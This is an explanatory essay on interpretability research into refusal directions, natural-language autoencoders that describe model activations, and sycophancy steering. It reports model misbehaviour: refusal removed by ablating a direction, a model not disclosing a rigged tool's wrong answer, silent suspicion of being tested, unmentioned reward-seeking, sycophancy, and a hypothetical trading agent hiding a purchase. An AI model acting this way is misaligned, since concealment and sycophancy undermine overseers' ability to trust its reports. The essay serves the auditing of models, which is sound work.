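Refusal was an early example of a behavior that seemed to depend on one simple internal state. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in activation space that controlled whether a model refused a request. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

Later work complicated this account. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of activation space, with up to five independent dimensions, in which every direction controls refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues also separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. Some prompts can stop a model from refusing while it still represents the request as harmful, so "it no longer thinks this is dangerous" would be a poor explanation of why the model complied.

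Joad and colleagues compared different kinds of refusal and found that they share a core set of features and that each kind also has some of its own. Steering along a single direction changes many of these features together, which makes refusal look simpler than it is.

Directions with different names can also have similar effects. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users regardless of whether they are right. Vectors for general roles such as a skeptic or a judge were not made for this purpose, but the best of them achieved 68% of the effect of a dedicated sycophancy vector in one model and 98% in another. The role vectors pointed in quite different directions from the dedicated one. According to the paper, this doesn't show that they work by different mechanisms, because different changes at one layer might lead to the same later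 computation.

### Turning activations into English

Researchers can have a model describe an internal state instead of choosing a label such as "evil" in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for this that Anthropic has used to audit its models. The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a few short passages of English about it. The second reads only those passages and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards both copies for making the reconstruction close to the original.

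Researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the mean scores 0. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward doesn't require the passages to be true, or even readable. To get readable English, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude. They had prompted Claude to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. A penalty then kept the writing from drifting too far from this style.

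The descriptions can suggest good hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as really a Russian speaker. This led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

Another case is closer to the trading agent's denial. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, along with a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions mentioned deception only where the model was giving its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. A separate analysis of the model's features confirmed that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied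 mainly on that result. An auditor who searched the descriptions for "deception" without checking where the word appeared could easily have reported an intent to deceive.

### Identifying a state and describing what it does

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstructing an activation well from a description doesn't show that the description is true. They imagine a description that says a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that this state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the state. If so, the reconstruction could be equally good without the second claim, or with a false claim in its place.

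A description of the trading agent's activation might read, "Question about the merger; the agent is planning to hide its purchase." The words about the merger could help reconstruct the activation whether or not the agent was planning anything. The words about hiding might also help just because they often occur in similar contexts. Either way, we can't tell from a high score what the state contributes to the agent's answer.

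Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that false claims related to the text also helped more than unrelated false claims. This suggests that the score rises when claims are close to the right subject, as true claims usually are. The test also covered only claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

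*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested the objection directly on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In one version of the training, Claude wrote false statements about each text instead of sensible summaries. The resulting autoencoder's claims were implausible 99.3% of the time, but it still scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal version. Only 7.6% of the normal version's claims were plausible after the training that rewarded reconstruction, down from 21% before it.

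Part of the reason may be that even the false statements usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder initially trained on only the passage about the end of each text still reached 0.67. So a description can score well by getting the last word right, even if nearly everything else in it is wrong.

Larger models do better but still make many errors. For Opus 4.6, 64% of the autoencoder's claims about general themes were correct, as were 24% of its claims about details. The test on Qwen2.5-7B also measured only whether claims fit the text, so we can't infer from it how often claims about a model's beliefs or plans are false.

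The same training did remove one kind of false content. When the researchers had Claude end every summary with a demand that Carthage be destroyed, the autoencoder dropped the sentence within 100 training steps. The sentence was the same every time, so it carried no information about the activation. A false label that always accompanied a particular state would carry such information, so training would be less likely to remove it. For example, the label "planning to deceive" could survive if it consistently appeared when a model was merely noticing an inconsistency.

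Fraser-Taliente and colleagues know about most of these problems and advise researchers to use the descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means. Šekrst and Geld object that this advice is hardest to follow in the most important cases. With the rigged tool, researchers knew the right answer and could examine the calculation. They have no such independent record of whether a model has a hidden aim or believes it is being tested.

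The descriptions suggest, for example, that Opus 4.6 often suspects it is being tested without saying so. In 10 of 16 evaluations, this suspicion appeared in the descriptions for more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned it. The rate fell, or at least didn't rise, when researchers made the prompts more realistic, as we would expect if the model suspected a test. But we would expect the same if the internal state only represented artificial wording or the format of an exam question.

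### Rewarded or penalized

Steering is a better test than reconstruction because it shows what happens when a state changes. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, with and without a rule in the system prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without the rule, but with it the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward.

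The autoencoder described even numbers as rewarded. The researchers edited its descriptions to say that even numbers were penalized, then used the second copy to turn both versions back into activations. They added the difference between these activations to the model's activations at a single token near the end of the reward rule. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, while adding a random vector instead had less effect.

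Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this evidence that the description had captured the model's belief about the reward. They replaced "reward" with "penalty" and did not ask for odd numbers, so it is hard to argue that steering simply promoted a word in the new description. In an earlier experiment, they had changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" by editing the descriptions in the same way, but there the new description contained the word "mouse".

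Šekrst and Geld accept that the state helps cause the choice. They point out that the state could be a belief, a representation of the task's instructions, a tendency towards a particular output or something else. Each would respond to the edit the same way.

A further experiment could rule out some of the alternatives by using a prompt that tells the model to aim for the lowest possible score. If the edit makes the model believe that even numbers are penalized, the model should now give more even numbers, whereas if the edit only makes odd numbers more likely, the model should still give more odd ones. To distinguish a belief about the reward from a representation of what the prompt says about the reward, researchers would also need cases where the model has reason to think that the prompt is wrong.

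The result itself may also be fragile. Changing the reward size greatly altered how often Opus 4.6 gave even numbers, and the behavior did not seem to replicate on the publicly available version of the model.

### What a sycophancy direction changes

Steering can also seem more specific than it is. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, June 2026) tested a direction meant to reduce sycophancy in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The usual test checks whether steering makes a model agree less often with users' opinions. Buchan also checked whether it reduced agreement with true statements.

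The study covered 25 topics and presented two opposing claims about each, such as "Cats are better than dogs" and "Dogs are better than cats". A model that agrees with both is probably just agreeing with the user. Testing both claims also prevents researchers from mistaking a consistent opinion for sycophancy. For example, the model sided with books over movies in 90% of its answers to that claim, but it usually rejected the opposite one.

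Buchan computed the steering direction by subtracting the model's average activations when it agreed from those when it disagreed. Before steering, the model agreed with about 93% of claims on the sycophantic topics and 96% of well-established facts. Steering cut sycophantic agreement by 89%, but it also cut factual agreement by 14% and made the model less likely to affirm that the Earth is round.

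The two kinds of agreement were easier to tell apart in the model's activations, which varied along largely different directions for each kind. These directions overlapped much less than those from random divisions of the same data. But the steering direction was about equally aligned with both, so it didn't distinguish them. It is unclear why steering affected sycophantic agreement so much more. The difference might arise as the model generates its answer, or it might come from individual attention heads whose contributions are hard to see once the layer adds them together.

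Buchan points out that "sycophancy direction" is an intent-level label. Researchers who use it assume that a pattern of behavior, deferring to the user, corresponds to one direction in the network. In this case, the direction corresponded more closely to agreement in general. The model did represent sycophantic agreement differently from factual agreement, so sycophancy is still a meaningful category, but researchers may have attached the label to the wrong part of the network.

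Steering also did more harm when there was little sycophancy to remove. The model was sycophantic when the prompt asked it to talk like a friend. With a neutral prompt, it agreed with only 5% of the claims on the sycophantic topics, and weaker steering along the same direction reduced its agreement with facts from 100% to 70%. With the friendly prompt, steering of that strength reduced factual agreement by only 3%. These results come from one small model and one simple way of computing a direction. When Buchan tried the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct, steering had too little effect for a useful comparison.

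Researchers could run the same kind of check on a "deception direction" in the trading agent. If removing the direction makes the agent admit that it knew about the merger, they should then remove it from a second agent that never received the tip and truthfully answers "No". If that agent starts to answer "Yes", the direction controls denial rather than deception. If it keeps answering "No", they could reverse the question, as Shkolnikov did, so that the lie is "Yes". The label "deception direction" would be much better justified if removing the direction eliminated the false answer to both versions of the question and left true answers unchanged.
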